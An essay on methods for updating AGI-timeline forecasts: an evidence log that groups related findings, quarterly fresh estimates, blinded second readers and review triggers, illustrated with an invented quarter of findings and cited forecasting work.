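Suppose a forecaster who puts the probability of transformative AI by 2035 at 30% hears six findings in one quarter. A company's new model sets records in coding, mathematics and professional work. A prominent forecaster cites the records and moves their date two years earlier. A research team fails to replicate a paper from the previous spring that reported that AI agents doubled a laboratory's output. A rival company releases a model that falls below the trend.

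Without a log, the forecaster judges each finding as it arrives:

| Finding | Likelihood ratio | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Coding record | 1.2 | 34.0% |
| Mathematics record | 1.2 | 38.2% |
| Professional-work record | 1.2 | 42.5% |
| Prominent forecaster's revision | 1.15 | 46.0% |
| Failed replication | 0.95 | 44.7% |
| Slower-than-trend release | 0.85 | 40.7% |

None of these ratios looks unreasonable by itself. With the log, the same forecaster has three groups:

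| Group | Likelihood ratio | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| New model (three records and the revision they prompted) | 1.25 | 34.9% |
| Paper on laboratory output (failed replication) | 0.875 | 31.9% |
| Rival's model (slower-than-trend release) | 0.85 | 28.5% |

For the first group, the forecaster estimates the probability of seeing both a model this strong and the reaction to it. They put it at 75% if transformative AI arrives by 2035 and 60% if it doesn't, a likelihood ratio of 1.25. This is slightly higher than one record alone would justify, because the other two records and the prominent forecaster's opinion add a little evidence.

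The forecaster gets the second ratio by looking up an old log entry, which shows that they gave the paper a ratio of 1.2 in the spring. They now think the paper and the failed replication together justify a ratio of only 1.05, so the failed replication's ratio is 1.05/1.2, or 0.875. Without the log, the forecaster had forgotten how much the paper had raised their estimate, so they lowered it too little.

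The two results are 12 points apart and on opposite sides of 30%. Grouping the four related findings accounts for about 10.5 points of the gap, and looking up the old ratio accounts for the other 1.7. The findings in this example overlap more than usual. If all the findings in a quarter were unrelated, grouping would change nothing.

### Starting again every quarter

A log doesn't correct a bad starting estimate, and a forecaster who always begins from the last number may never question that estimate. About every three months, they should put the last number aside, reread the exact question, choose a starting point such as a base rate or a trend model, and go through the log's groups as if for the first time. They should compare the result with the running estimate only after finishing these steps.

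This targets anchoring and the slow build-up of small errors. *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (2026) analyses a forecaster who anchors in this way, compromising between the best forecast and their previous one. In its example, the usual test, which looks for predictable patterns in the average forecast's revisions, can't detect the problem. A fresh estimate might, because it doesn't depend on the old series. (This is a mathematical argument, not an experiment on whether fresh estimates are better.)

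Rereading the question can matter more than new evidence. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) describes an AI forecaster that had to say whether Airbnb's shares would reach $188 in a particular week. It found a daily high of $189.33 and answered 98%, then lowered its estimate to 45% after reading the timing requirement more closely. AGI forecasters can make the same mistake if they count a striking result towards a milestone without checking how the milestone is defined.

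A fresh estimate is noisy, though. Murphy ran the same program five times on whether a geography website would display the name "Gulf of America" by July 2025. Every run started at 50%, but the runs searched differently, and their final answers had a standard deviation of 20 points. The average was 57%, and one run gave 28%. The website didn't make the change. Across many questions, averaging several runs improved accuracy. A forecaster whose fresh estimate differs from the running one by two or three points can therefore average the two. If the gap is ten points, as in the invented quarter, they should first look for the entries that caused it.

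Regular reviews can also fall behind schedule. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project planned to update its forecasts every quarter, but it lists the next update, titled "Q2.5", on August 16, four and a half months after the last. Lifland and colleagues blamed the delay on work on a new scenario and changes to their model. A shorter review that needs no new model would be easier to keep on schedule.

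### A second reader

A second reader can assign likelihood ratios to the logged findings in reverse order, without seeing the first reader's ratios or current estimate. Hiding the estimate prevents anchoring on it, and reversing the order makes any recency effect pull the two readers in opposite directions. The readers should compare ratios rather than final estimates, because they may have started from different probabilities.

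In the invented quarter, suppose a second reader gives the three groups ratios of 1.4, 0.9 and 0.8. Their product is 1.01, compared with the first reader's 0.93. The geometric mean of the two products is 0.97, which lowers the probability from 30% to just over 29%. The readers disagree about every group, but neither reader's ratios would bring the probability close to 41%.

Murphy's program used a version of this precaution. It removed the running probability from the notes before asking a language model to rate new evidence, so that the model wouldn't simply repeat the existing estimate. Murphy didn't measure whether that helped. The benefit from averaging separate runs is better established, and averaging log odds, which is what the geometric mean does here, worked slightly better than averaging probabilities. The benefit may be smaller for two people who follow the same news, because they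 will share some errors even if they make their estimates separately.

A second opinion can be less informative if forecasters talk before writing down their own estimates. For example, Kokotajlo's August figure for the growth of coding uplift partly reflected deference to Lifland and Greenblatt. If all three had written down a figure before comparing them, readers could have seen how much they disagreed.

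Even readers who aren't blinded can catch errors. A commenter on *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* objected that Greenblatt seemed to rely on time horizons doubling about every seven months, when recent evidence pointed to about three and a half. Greenblatt's post had extrapolated to a 16-hour horizon by the end of 2026. The commenter was closer, according to METR's November figures. But another reader of the same post expected progress to level off by the end of 2025, so a second opinion is useful only if the forecaster can tell which objections are good.

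### Whether the log is falsely precise

One objection is that 0.875 is a guess, despite its three decimal places. Multiplying guesses produces another guess, but a tidy table may persuade the person using it that the result is a measurement. Murphy's result gives this objection some support, because strict bookkeeping did worse than judgement there.

But the unaided forecaster also made six guesses, and rough bounds can still rule out some answers, as they can for a single finding. If the ratio for the new model's group could be anything from 1.1 to 1.5, the final estimate lies between 26% and 32%, so the forecaster shouldn't claim to know that it is 28.5%. To reach the unaided 41%, that group would need a ratio of about 2.2, which is more than the combined ratio of 1.99 that its four findings would have even if they were completely independent.

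A more serious problem is that the forecaster chooses the groups. Someone who wants a higher probability can split one group of findings that raise the estimate into two, and someone who wants a lower one can merge findings that deserve separate weight. Deciding on the groups before assigning any ratios makes this harder, as does letting the second reader draw up their own.

### A real break between reviews

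A forecaster who waits until the end of the quarter to revise an estimate could miss the start of an important development. A delay of a few weeks rarely matters much when forecasting transformative AI by 2035, but it can use up a good part of the time left before a milestone that might arrive in 2027. The forecaster should therefore keep revising the estimate as findings arrive and use the scheduled review to check it. Some results should trigger an early review.

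Forecasts stated in advance can trigger a review. Cotra published predictions for 2026 on January 14, and within weeks Planned Obsolescence (2026) reported that those for software engineering already felt much too conservative. She had noticed the miss about ten months before the predictions were due. The AI Futures Project would have benefited in the autumn from a standing rule to review its forecasts if any leading company reported that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of more than 1.4. Anthropic's own estimate would have triggered that review about six weeks before METR's report.

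Triggers also give false alarms. A forecaster who tracks twenty independent measures, and starts a review whenever one gives a result they thought had a 5% chance, should expect one such result per round on average, even if nothing has changed. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra describes deciding, after a run of AI results in mathematics, that her prediction that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top journal had clearly failed. When she checked, the outcome was more ambiguous than she had assumed, but the check led her to score all ten of her qualitative predictions five months early. A trigger should start a review, and the forecaster should change the estimate only if they find a reason to during that review.
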